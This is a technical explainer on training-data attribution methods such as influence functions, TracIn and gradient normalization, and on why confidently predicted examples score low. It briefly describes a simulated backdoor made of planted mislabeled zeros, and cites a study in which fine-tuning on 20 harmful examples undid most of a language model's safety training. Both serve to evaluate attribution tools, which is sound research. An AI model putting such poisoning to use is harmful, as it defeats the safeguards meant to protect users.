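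With more than two classes, an example with a higher loss can have a shorter logit gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention this without giving an example. Suppose a model gives one example's correct label a probability of 0.6 and a single other label the remaining 0.4. The loss is 0.51 and the logit gradient has length 0.57. For another example, the model gives the correct label 0.5 and splits the rest equally among a thousand other labels. The loss is higher, at 0.69, but the gradient is shorter, at 0.50.

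Because the spread of the remaining probability matters so little, an example with a lower loss can have a larger gradient at the logits only when the two examples' values of 1 − p are within a factor of 1.41 of each other. When the losses differ by orders of magnitude, the example with the higher loss also has the larger gradient at the logits.

The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the calculation. An example with a small residual could have an unusually large Jacobian, or a gradient in a direction that the inverse Hessian amplifies. Experiments are needed to determine whether these effects compensate for a low loss.

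### Frogs, airplanes and zeros

To test the argument, Hammoudeh and Lowd built a case in which they knew which images were responsible for a prediction. They took the 10,000 training images of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST that they labeled "airplane". The zeros imitate a backdoor attack, in which someone plants training examples to control a model's output on certain inputs.

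The experiment used frogs and airplanes because, of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, networks trained on these two alone divided the MNIST test images most evenly between the labels. The misclassification rate was 47.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the training data included the 150 zeros, the networks classified every MNIST test zero as an airplane, so the training zeros as a group had clearly determined these predictions.

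Hammoudeh and Lowd then trained 30 ResNet9 networks, a small type of image classifier, from different random starting points. For each network, they chose a random MNIST test image of a zero and ranked the training images by their influence on the network's prediction for it. A good method should rank the 150 training images of zeros at the top.

None of the standard methods (influence functions, representer points, TracIn and TracInCP) consistently placed the zeros among the five most influential images. Influence functions ranked frog images highest, although the network had classified the test image as an airplane.

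The training losses suggest why the zeros rank low. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude lower than the losses of many CIFAR-10 images, both during training and at the end. Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared the median gradient lengths of the two groups, and the ratio between them closely followed the losses. A gap this large is very hard to offset with better alignment to the test gradient. If a zero's gradient is a thousandth as long as a frog's, its dot product with the test gradient is lower than that of a frog with a cosine similarity of 0.002, even if the zero's gradient is perfectly aligned.

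The zeros had such low losses partly because there were so many of them. They look alike and are easy to distinguish from photographs, so learning one makes the others easier to predict. The more the model learns from a group of similar examples, the smaller each example's gradient becomes and the less influential it appears.

Hammoudeh and Lowd confirmed the role of gradient size by dividing each gradient by its length. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the zeros come first and about 0.015 if the order is random. Every method's score rose, by up to 25 times, and the five highest-ranked images were now consistently zeros. The maximum is 1, so a score that rose 25-fold must have started at 0.04 or lower, not far above chance.

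This is good evidence that gradient size caused much of the failure, since nothing else in the formulas changed. It was probably not the only cause, because TracInCP still beat the other methods by a wide margin after the correction. The task also suited a comparison of directions unusually well, because the zeros differed sharply from all the other images.

### Why checkpoints help

Influence functions and representer points, which use only the final model, performed up to ten times worse than TracIn and TracInCP. By the end of training, the network fit the zeros so well that their residuals were tiny. At some earlier checkpoints, the zeros had a higher loss than the photographs and gradients large enough to affect the score.

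Pruthi and colleagues had already noticed that checkpoints from late in training carry little information. In an experiment on MNIST, TracInCP scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched scores from the full sequence of training steps better than scores from the last checkpoint did. They recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, and warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy because its gradients are small.

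Using checkpoints reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. An example that the model learns quickly has a large residual at only one or two checkpoints, and the others add almost nothing to its score. If the model never learns an example well, the residual is large at every checkpoint and the score keeps accumulating. The gradient of the test zero also shrinks as the network learns it, which further reduces the weight of later checkpoints.

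HyDRA, a related method that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe in their survey, adds up the training example's gradients over the whole run, as TracIn does, but compares the total with the test example's gradient from the final model. The steps at which the model was learning the training example therefore keep their full weight, even if the model already predicted the test example confidently by then.

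### Two copies can get different scores

TracIn scores a training example using only the steps that train on it, so the score depends on how well the model predicts the example then. Two identical examples in different batches can therefore get very different scores.

The earlier toy model, whose only parameter is the logit margin, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose its example appears twice in the training data and the test example is identical to it. The margin starts at 0 and the step size is 10. The first copy has a residual of 0.5, so its step raises the margin to 5 and cuts the test loss from 0.693 to 0.0067. The second copy then has a residual of only 0.0067, so its step raises the margin by 0.067 and lowers the test loss by about 0.0004. The idealized TracIn score of the first copy is almost 1,600 times that of the second, and shuffling the data could swap the two scores.

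Something similar happened in the experiment with the zeros. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third pass through the data. TracIn therefore gave far more credit to zeros that appeared early in that pass than to later ones, although both groups had much the same effect on the predictions.

The unequal scores are correct for that particular run, in which the first copy lowered the loss more. But people usually want to know what an example contributes in general, which shouldn't depend on a random shuffle. TracInCP gives both copies the same score because it evaluates every example at every checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement on the idealized definition, and Hammoudeh and Lowd cite it to explain why TracInCP did better than TracIn on the zeros.

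### Large gradients still matter

Training on an example with a large gradient does change the model more, and Hammoudeh and Lowd don't dispute this. They object that the approximations behind influence scores exaggerate the importance of gradient size, often until little else affects the ranking.

As a result, the same training examples appear influential for many unrelated predictions. When Pruthi and colleagues used TracInCP to explain a classifier of Wikipedia articles, misclassified training examples had such large gradients that they ranked as strong influences on many different test articles. The researchers removed these examples from the lists to find a clearer pattern, and did the same for a classifier of photographs.

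However, gradient size is useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. In another test, Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and tried to find them by self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. At each checkpoint, TracInCP's measure of self-influence is proportional to the squared length of the example's gradient, so it doesn't depend on the gradient's direction. The top 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, while the top 20% of the rankings from influence functions and representer points each contained fewer than half.

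When the influence-function formula's assumptions hold, the residual also belongs in it. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten ones from sevens, then recalculated the scores without the training example's residual, 1 − p. Many examples with a full score near zero then seemed highly influential. This comparison uses the full formula as the standard, which is reasonable for such a simple model. In a similar model for all ten digits, the scores closely matched the effects of removing single examples and retraining. But Koh and Liang checked only the 500 examples with the largest scores, so this match provides little evidence about low-scoring examples.

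The experiment with the zeros has the opposite limitation, because Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the effect of adding all 150 images, not of removing one. Removing one image would probably change very little, as with the duplicates in the toy model, so a score near zero could be a correct estimate of that effect. The experiment does show that images can matter as a group even when each has a low score, and that the images ranked highest may have little to do with the prediction.

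Researchers have responded to the criticism in different ways. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) normalize gradients when they test influence functions on language models, so that unusually large ones don't dominate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, also divides by the size of the training gradient. By contrast, *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) uses the plain dot product to score the training data of a language-tutoring model.

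*When unlearning is free* (2025) goes further and treats a small gradient as a possible sign that an example had little impact. It does this to save computation in machine unlearning, which removes the effects of chosen data from a trained model. An example should influence the model's prediction on itself more than its predictions on other examples, so if even this self-influence is small, the model probably didn't rely on the example. This reasoning can fail when there are many similar images, as with the zeros. Most of them had small gradients for much of training, so this test could well mark them as unimportant. If an unlearning procedure skipped them, the network would keep classifying every zero as an airplane.

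## Does a low score mean the example did not matter?

The 150 handwritten zeros controlled a prediction as a group, but removing any one of them would probably have changed very little. Whether a low score is a mistake therefore depends on what it means for an example to matter. It could mean that the model would change if it were retrained without that example, or without that example and all the others like it. It could also mean that the example helped change the model during training, even if other examples could have done the same. A low score can be correct about the effect of removing one example and badly wrong about the effect of removing the group or about what the example contributed during training.

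### Ten identical examples

A model with one weight is small enough to calculate all three quantities. The figures for it in this section are this report's own calculation. The model is a logistic regression with weight w and ten identical training examples, each with an input of 1 and a positive label, so w is also the logit margin of every example. Training minimizes the summed loss plus a small penalty on large weights:

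10·log(1 + e^−w) + (0.01/2)·w².

The examples push the weight up with a total force of 10·(1 − p), and the penalty pulls it down with a force of 0.01·w. The two balance at w ≈ 5.245, where p is 0.9948 and each example has a loss of only 0.0053.

To get one example's influence score on w, we divide its gradient by the curvature of the whole training objective. Each example adds p(1 − p) to the curvature and the penalty adds 0.01:

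(1 − p) / (10·p(1 − p) + 0.01) = 0.00525 / 0.0622 ≈ 0.084.

Retraining on the other nine examples lowers w by about 0.089, so the score is nearly right. The example makes little difference by itself, since p falls only from 0.9948 to 0.9943.

Removing all ten copies lowers w from 5.245 to 0 and p to 0.5. The ten scores add up to 0.84, less than a sixth of the change in w. The sum is too small because one copy alone has most of the effect of all ten. With only one copy left, w is still 3.36 and p is 0.966.

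The ten examples are identical, so each contributed a tenth of the final weight during training, or 0.52. This is six times its influence score. The representer-point formula of Yeh and colleagues divides the residual, 0.00525, by the penalty strength, 0.01, and gives the same value.

### Damping decides whether confident examples vanish

The gradient in this example is tiny, but the influence score isn't, because the curvature is tiny too. Near certainty, 1 − p and p(1 − p) are almost the same number. At the minimum, the strength of the penalty must equal 10·(1 − p)/w, and substituting this into the score cancels the confidence factor completely:

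score = 1 / (10·(p + 1/w)).

Weakening the penalty a hundredfold raises w to 9.28 and makes each example's gradient 56 times smaller. The score still rises slightly, from 0.084 to 0.090.

Damping upsets this balance because it adds a constant to the curvature, so that software can invert it, that doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. With a damping of 1, the denominator in the example grows from 0.062 to 1.062 and the score drops from 0.084 to about 0.005. With the weaker penalty, the score drops from 0.090 to 0.00009. Once the damping is much larger than the curvature, the score is roughly the gradient divided by a constant, and confidently predicted examples rank at the bottom.

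Whether damping is too strong depends partly on whether the code sums or averages the loss over the n examples. Many tools average it, and a damping of λ on the average is equivalent to nλ on the sum. The same λ can therefore be harmless for a small dataset and far too strong for a large one.

The confidence factor cancels only if most of the curvature in an example's direction comes from examples that are about equally confident. An example with an input of 1 adds the most curvature, 0.25, when its p is 0.5. If an uncertain example added that much here and the other examples kept their gradients, the others' scores would each fall to 0.017 without damping. That lower score would roughly match the effect of removing one of them, because the uncertain example would keep the weight from moving much.

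### The one-step Newton formula

An influence function treats the curvature as fixed, although removing an example also removes the curvature it contributed. A better estimate comes from taking one step of Newton's method, which uses both gradient and curvature, toward the minimum for the remaining data. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give the formula for logistic regression and credit it to Pregibon's work from 1981. Removing a training example with a positive label lowers the test example's logit by about

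(1 − p) · x′ᵀH⁻¹x / (1 − p(1 − p) · xᵀH⁻¹x).

Here x is the training input, x′ is the test input, and p is the training example's target probability. H is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)·xⱼxⱼᵀ over all training examples, plus the curvature of any penalty.

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both H and the denominator. In H, it sets how much each example adds to the curvature of the loss, which limits how far the weights move. In the denominator, it corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed. The quantity p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature in its direction.

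In the model with ten copies, each copy has a leverage of 0.084. The correction raises the score from 0.084 to 0.092, slightly above the true change of 0.089. If the training set held only one copy, the weight would settle at 3.36 and removing the example would return it to zero, but the influence score would be only 0.79. The leverage would be 0.76, and the Newton formula would give exactly 3.36. So an influence score can greatly understate the effect of removing even one example when nothing else in the data resembles it.

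Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, multiply each influence score by this correction, 1/(1 − leverage), and add up the rescaled scores for a group. They tested the method on five classification tasks with images, text and audio, training a logistic regression on features from each. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the data and retrained, ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled scores were close to it. The difference between the two methods was largest when there were few examples relative to the number of features, or when the penalty was weak.

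But rescaling doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. In the ten-copy model, the rescaled scores add up to 0.92, still far below 5.245. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the sum of the rescaled scores is close to a Newton step for the whole group only if the examples overlap little, and identical examples overlap completely.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), by the same two researchers, explains why the correction matters more in high dimensions. They analyze logistic regression with random Gaussian inputs, n training examples and d features, and remove k examples at random. If n is large enough, the Newton step's average error scales as kd/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of roughly √(d/k).

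Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, write the same formula for other losses, replacing 1 − p with the first derivative of the loss and p(1 − p) with the second. They prove that the Newton approximation adds little error for models with fewer parameters than training examples. TRAK, a method for neural networks, also uses other approximations, which can add much more error.

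### Removing a group

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) extends the Newton formula to k identical copies of an example by dividing the sum of their influence scores by 1 minus k times the leverage. The table shows both estimates for the one-weight model.

| Copies removed | True fall in w | Sum of influence scores | Newton estimate |
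|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 0.76 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 5.245 | 0.84 | 5.245 |

The Newton estimate is exact when all ten copies are removed, because the remaining penalty is quadratic and one Newton step finds the minimum of a quadratic function. It overshoots when only nine are removed, because the loss on the last copy gains curvature as the model becomes less confident about it, and a single step can't account for that change.

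Influence scores underestimate the effect of removing a group by a factor that depends on how much support for a pattern remains after the removal. The ranking of groups would still be right if this factor were the same for all of them. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which removing some groups leaves almost no support for a pattern, while removing others leaves plenty, and the influence scores ranked these groups poorly.

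Summed influence scores did better on real data. "On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects" (Koh et al., 2019) reports tests with logistic regression models on five datasets. For each dataset, the models were retrained without each of 1,700 groups, which contained between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. The rank correlation between a group's summed scores and the actual effect of removing it was between 0.89 and 0.99. As in the one-weight model, the sums generally underestimated the effect, except for some effects on test loss.

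This is good evidence that low-scoring groups are usually less important in linear models. It is weaker evidence about confident examples, because Koh and colleagues formed groups by shared features, clusters, class labels, influence scores and random choice, but didn't select any by loss. The remaining examples can also be enough to support a well-learned pattern after a group is removed, as they are in the one-weight model until the last copy is gone.

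A group's total score can also be near zero because strong examples with opposite effects cancel out, not only because every example is weak, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They find that the group estimate tends to have larger errors when individual scores vary more within the group. To correct for this, they divide the group into clusters and reweight each cluster's contribution, accounting for the curvature of the removed examples. For identical copies, this method reduces to the Newton step in the table.

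### What the scores estimate in a neural network

Logistic regression has one best solution, and retraining always finds it. A neural network has many, and the one it reaches depends on where training starts and when it stops. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify five reasons why influence functions disagree with retraining:

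- The influence function describes a small change to the finished model, while retraining starts from scratch.
- Damping penalizes movement away from the finished parameters.
- The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but people often stop it earlier.
- The formula approximates a curved response by a straight line.
- Software inverts the curvature only approximately.

They measured each contribution in models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. In neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the disagreement. The last two, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were usually much smaller.

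Bae and colleagues therefore define a different target, the proximal Bregman response function, which influence functions approximate well. To calculate it, we start from the trained model and minimize an objective with three terms. The first penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data, the second subtracts the loss on the example to be removed, and the third penalizes changes in the parameters.

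The experiment compared the three targets on MNIST by removing 20 random training images, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between each target and the change in test loss predicted by the influence function.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
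| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty removals make each individual correlation imprecise, but the pattern is clear. Influence functions told Bae and colleagues almost nothing about retraining from scratch.

The new target explains why confident examples score low. With cross-entropy, penalizing changes in the predictions amounts to training on the finished model's own probabilities instead of the original labels. This includes its probabilities for the removed example. In a two-class model, the loss on these soft labels minus the example's original loss works out to

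(1 − p)·m,

where p is the finished model's target probability, which stays fixed, and m is the margin, which can change. So "removing" the example only pushes its margin down with a constant force of 1 − p, while its soft label continues to teach the model nearly the same thing. For a confident example this force is tiny, so the model moves far only if the damping and the curvature are small as well.

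Bae and colleagues argue that their target is still useful, for instance for finding mislabeled examples. They also note that retraining without an example can change a model just because it trains for longer. Both points are fair, but their target measures how the finished model would respond to an example, not what the example contributed during training.

The distinction also matters for language models, whose tools use the same approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses damped curvature and interprets its scores as approximating this response, not retraining. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line approximation gets sharply worse as more examples are removed, so even this interpretation is less reliable for large groups.

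### Perfectly fitted examples that the model depends on

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured the effect of leaving out single examples by retraining instead of using gradients. They define the memorization of a training example as

P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means the model almost always classifies the example correctly if it was in the training data and almost always misclassifies it otherwise.

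Retraining separately without each example would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, two collections of labeled photographs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization value of at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had a value above 0.25. Networks of this kind typically classify 95–100% of their training images correctly, so a good fit to an image doesn't mean that the model would have classified it correctly without training on it.

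Some of these images also help the model classify new ones. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorized training image substantially raised accuracy on a particular test image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Most of those test images depended strongly on just one training image.

These results show that a well-fitted example can matter by itself. They don't show that influence functions miss such examples, because Feldman and Zhang didn't compare their results with influence functions. The two researchers also recorded whether predictions were correct, not the target probabilities, and a correct prediction can still have a sizable gradient. The memorized images were mostly atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled, so they may well have had larger gradients than typical images. The easiest images,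 which probably have the lowest losses, tended to have memorization values near zero. For these images, a low score is accurate about the effect of removing one image but, as with the ten copies, doesn't show what removing the whole group would do.

A failed shortcut in the same study is more directly relevant to gradient methods. To save time, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This reduced the number of images with memorization above 0.25 from 18,099 to 38. The network had already learned its features from every image, including the ones missing from a subset. A score computed only from the last layer, such as a representer point, can't measure what an example contributed to the features below it.

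### Language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on harmless examples mixed with 20 harmful ones, which was enough to undo most of the models' safety training. They then checked whether the training example with the highest score for a harmful response was itself harmful.

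When half of the examples were harmful, three gradient-based methods were right at least 92.5% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, their accuracy was between 0.1% and 7.3%, which is worse than the 8% expected from choosing an example at random. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations was right 97.7% of the time.

Results worse than chance suggest that the same harmless examples ranked highest for many different responses. Large gradients could cause this, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a gradient's size from the effect of its direction.

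Li and colleagues propose three explanations, the first of which concerns damping. They argue that the curvature matrix of a fine-tuned language model has low rank, meaning it is zero in most directions, so adding damping makes its inverse almost a multiple of the identity matrix. The influence function then reduces to a dot product of gradients. In their experiments, a method that uses the curvature gave nearly the same results as one that ignores it.

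But low rank isn't enough for this conclusion. In a direction with curvature c and damping λ, the inverse is 1/(c + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if c is much smaller than λ. With the usual Gauss–Newton approximation to the curvature, training gradients have no component in directions of zero curvature, so those directions don't affect the score. The argument works better for confident examples, because they contribute little to the curvature. Damping can then dominate even when the matrix has full rank, as in the one-weight model.

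The second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the scores varied between checkpoints. The third is that changes in parameters don't reliably reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This is a weaker objection, because an influence score multiplies the parameters' movement by the test example's gradient, so it depends on the direction of the movement as well as the distance.

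Most of these tests also assume that the influential examples are those in the same category as the response. That is plausible for the harmful data, but assuming it isn't the same as testing it by removing individual examples and retraining. Li and colleagues did fine-tune models on the examples each method selected. The representation method's choices gave better results on two of three tasks, and all methods did about equally well on the third.

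Later retraining tests have found more benefit from using curvature. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the results with the predictions of several methods. EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer, consistently did better than a plain dot product of gradients. This shows that curvature can provide useful information when a method estimates it well, though it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' results for language models.

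### Looking at nearby parameters

Kreer and colleagues' own method avoids inverting the curvature altogether. It considers many parameter settings near the finished model and asks whether the loss on a training example rises and falls together with the loss on a test example. If so, the two examples depend on the parameters in similar ways. The score is

−Cov(training loss, test loss),

where Cov is the covariance over these nearby settings. The score estimates how the average test loss would change if the training example received slightly more weight, so a negative value means that the example helps.

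The method chooses the settings by taking repeated training steps with added random noise, while an extra term pulls the parameters back toward the finished model. This produces settings with a low training loss more often than ones with a high loss. The method records the loss on each example of interest at every step, then calculates the covariances at the end.

A training example could have almost no gradient at the finished model but a substantial one a short distance away, and the covariance would detect this. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their score is the ordinary damped influence function, with the strength of the pull as the damping. The next term depends on the curvature of the two losses instead of their gradients. But a confident example also has small curvature at the finished model, because the curvature contains the same factor of 1 − p.

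In the one-weight model, we can use the weight itself in place of the test loss. With a pull of strength 1, the covariance gives a score of about 0.007, compared with 0.005 from the influence function with a damping of 1, so including nearby weights recovers some of the missing signal. Both scores are far below the undamped score of 0.084 because the strong pull keeps the method from reaching weights where the model would be noticeably less confident.

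On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse than EK-FAC when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model. They attribute the worse result to the difficulty of sampling parameter settings for language models.

Their main results don't separate examples by training loss, so they can't show whether the method handles confidently predicted examples more accurately. Retraining on random subsets is also a poor way to find out. If an example appeared ten times in the data and each subset contained half of the data, all ten copies would be left out only about once in a thousand runs. In nearly all the other runs, the model would learn the same thing from the remaining copies, and the copies' low scores would appear correct.

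## What dividing by gradient size fixes and breaks

Confidently predicted examples can score low because their gradients are short, and dividing each gradient by its length corrects for this. Hammoudeh and Lowd brought the handwritten zeros to the top of their rankings this way, and many later tools do something similar. The division removes the confidence factor, 1 − p, along with everything else that affected the gradient's length. Only the direction remains, so the ranking can be no better than the information in that direction.

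### Five ways to rescale a gradient

Unit normalization replaces a gradient g with g/‖g‖, which has length 1. Applying it to both the training gradient g and the test gradient g′ turns their dot product into their cosine similarity:

cos(g, g′) = gᵀg′ / (‖g‖·‖g′‖).

The cosine between the training and test gradients ranks training examples by how much each would lower the test loss if every example moved the parameters the same small distance. Hammoudeh and Lowd's gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) sums these cosines over saved checkpoints, weighted by step size. It is TracInCP with both gradients normalized. Normalizing the test gradient affects the ranking only when scores are summed over checkpoints, where it keeps the few checkpoints with a large test gradient from dominating.

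They normalize representer points too, by replacing the residual with its sign. With softmax, the residual at an example's own label is always negative, so the normalized score depends only on how similar the hidden states are, not on the training label.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite proposed relative influence in 2020, because influence functions kept returning the same few training examples with large gradients. As Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, explain, the method looks for the example whose reweighting can change the test loss most while moving the parameters no farther than some distance δ. Changing the example's weight by ε moves the parameters by ε·H⁻¹g, where H is the curvature matrix. The largest permitted ε is therefore δ/‖H⁻¹g‖, which gives the score

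g′ᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖.

A second version limits the change in the overall training loss instead of the distance. Near a minimum, that change is about ½ε²·gᵀH⁻¹g, so this version divides by √(gᵀH⁻¹g). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the basis of TrackStar, its method for tracing a model's factual answers to its pretraining data. In both versions, the confidence factor of a single-token example cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

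Layer-by-layer normalization corrects an imbalance between layers. In an image classifier with a backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the test gradient's length. Dividing each layer's part of the gradient by its own length makes the score a sum of cosines, one per layer, so every layer counts equally.

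A fourth approach uses the optimizer's second moments. Optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor keep a running average V of each parameter's squared gradient and divide their updates by √V. Chang and colleagues also divide the gradients they compare by √V, which brings the comparison closer to the steps the optimizer took. Dividing both gradients gives g′ᵀV⁻¹g, an influence function with a diagonal curvature matrix. But V is the same for every training example, so dividing by √V can't remove an individual example's confidence factor.

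Finally, some corrections adjust for the number of tokens in a document. If n token gradients have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows like √n and the length of their average shrinks like 1/√n. A dot product can therefore favor long documents if the code sums over tokens and short ones if it averages. Yu and colleagues found that averaging favored short documents when documents of about 250 tokens competed with 12-token distractors that imitated the query. When they switched to summing, the share of correct documents retrieved by EK-FAC, an influence method, rose from 6% to 44%.

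Cosine similarity is the same whether a document's token gradients are summed or averaged, because the number of tokens, n, cancels. It still penalizes long documents that mention a fact only once. If the n token gradients are equal in size and perpendicular to one another, and one of them points in the same direction as the test gradient, the cosine is only 1/√n.

### Two examples ranked four ways

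Suppose a model has two parameters and the test gradient is (1, 0). Training example A has a high loss and the gradient (0.05, 1), which is almost perpendicular to the test gradient. Training example B, which the model predicts confidently, has the gradient (0.009, 0.004), which is about a hundredth as long as A's but well aligned with the test gradient. The curvature and the average squared gradient are both 0.04 for the first parameter and 1 for the second.

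| Score | A: high loss, weak alignment | B: low loss, strong alignment | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.050 | 0.009 | A |
| Dot product divided by second moments | 1.25 | 0.225 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.05 | 0.91 | B |
| Relative influence | 0.78 | 1.00 | B |

If B's gradient shrank by another factor of ten, its first two scores would shrink with it and the last two would stay the same. A's score is much closer to B's under relative influence than under cosine similarity because the first parameter has low curvature. Reweighting A moves the parameters in the direction (1.25, 1), which is much closer to the test gradient than A's own gradient is.

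These rankings are all calculated correctly. One small step of ordinary gradient descent on A would lower the test loss 5.6 times as much as a step on B. Cosine similarity instead compares steps of equal length, and B would need a learning rate about a hundred times A's to take a step as long.

### Retraining tests disagree

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested whether normalization helps with ordinary data by removing the highest-ranked training images and retraining. They pretrained a ResNet9 network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. They chose a test image that such networks misclassified 10–20% of the time, ranked the training images by their influence on it, removed the top few percent and trained 20 new models from the same pretrained network. They considered a ranking better if these models misclassified the test image more often. They ran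 30 trials for each of five pairs of classes.

The normalized versions of influence functions, TracIn and TracInCP did as well as or better than the originals at every removal percentage. Versions normalized layer by layer did best overall, although GAS was slightly ahead when the researchers removed a large share of the data. When the researchers removed 10% or more, the advantage of normalized influence functions shrank, but GAS kept its lead over TracIn and TracInCP. The researchers left out representer points, which had done worse than removing images at random.

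This is good evidence that normalization finds more influential groups, because it measures the effect of removing the images. The test images were borderline, which made an effect easier to detect, so the result may not hold for predictions the model makes reliably.

Park and colleagues got a less favorable result in the TRAK paper. They trained models on random subsets of the data and tested how well each method predicted those models' outputs. Scores based on the agreement between gradients did poorly.

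The results are compatible because the tests differ. Hammoudeh and Lowd needed only the right images at the top of the list. Park and colleagues had to add up the scores of all the examples in a random subset to predict its effect, so the relative sizes of the scores mattered as well. Cosine similarity discards part of that information. Finding examples that matter only as a group, like the ten identical copies, also does little to improve a method's result in a test on random subsets.

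### Tests on factual knowledge

The largest reported gains come from tests of how well a method finds the training text behind a language model's factual answers. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia. For each fact, they used TracIn to rank a few hundred candidate sentences, including all that stated the fact. Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, reported on a scale of 0 to 100. They also measured recall, the percentage of correct sentences that appeared in the top ten.

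The table shows how both measures changed when one correction was removed and the remaining settings were readjusted. The scores were calculated once from checkpoints of the original pretraining and once from fine-tuning checkpoints.

| Correction removed | Reciprocal rank, pretraining | Reciprocal rank, fine-tuning | Recall, pretraining | Recall, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit normalization | −32.9 ± 2.1 | −3.4 ± 4.9 | −28.1 ± 1.5 | −10.8 ± 2.2 |
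| Second moments | −7.2 ± 2.3 | −3.8 ± 4.8 | −2.4 ± 1.6 | −11.3 ± 2.1 |

With the pretraining checkpoints, normalization accounted for more than half of the best reciprocal rank, 62.4. With the fine-tuning checkpoints, removing normalization lowered reciprocal rank by 3.4 points, which is within the error, but it lowered recall by more than the error. Normalization therefore helped in both cases, though its effect on the rank of the first correct sentence after fine-tuning is uncertain.

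Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web documents, and traced its answers to 5,415 factual prompts back to training texts. They checked whether the highest-ranked texts stated the fact. They also took one more training step on each of the top ten and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

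| Texts searched | Unit normalization | Mean reciprocal rank (0 to 1) | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | No | 0.064 | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | Yes | 0.266 | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| All of C4 | No | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| All of C4 | Yes | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |

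Both scores for C4 already included the second-moment correction, so that correction can't replace unit normalization. The full method, which also reduces the weight of gradient components common to the whole task, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.338 on C4.

The last column is surprising because a plain dot product accounts for the size of a single training step, so it should predict the step's effect better. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization removes noise. Another possible reason is that optimizers such as Adafactor can limit the length of an update, which would reduce the advantage of a large gradient.

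Without normalization, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant documents, whose gradients were large because the code summed over tokens. Moving those documents down the ranking would improve the results even if every relevant text had an ordinary loss. So these gains don't show that normalization recovered texts the model already predicted confidently.

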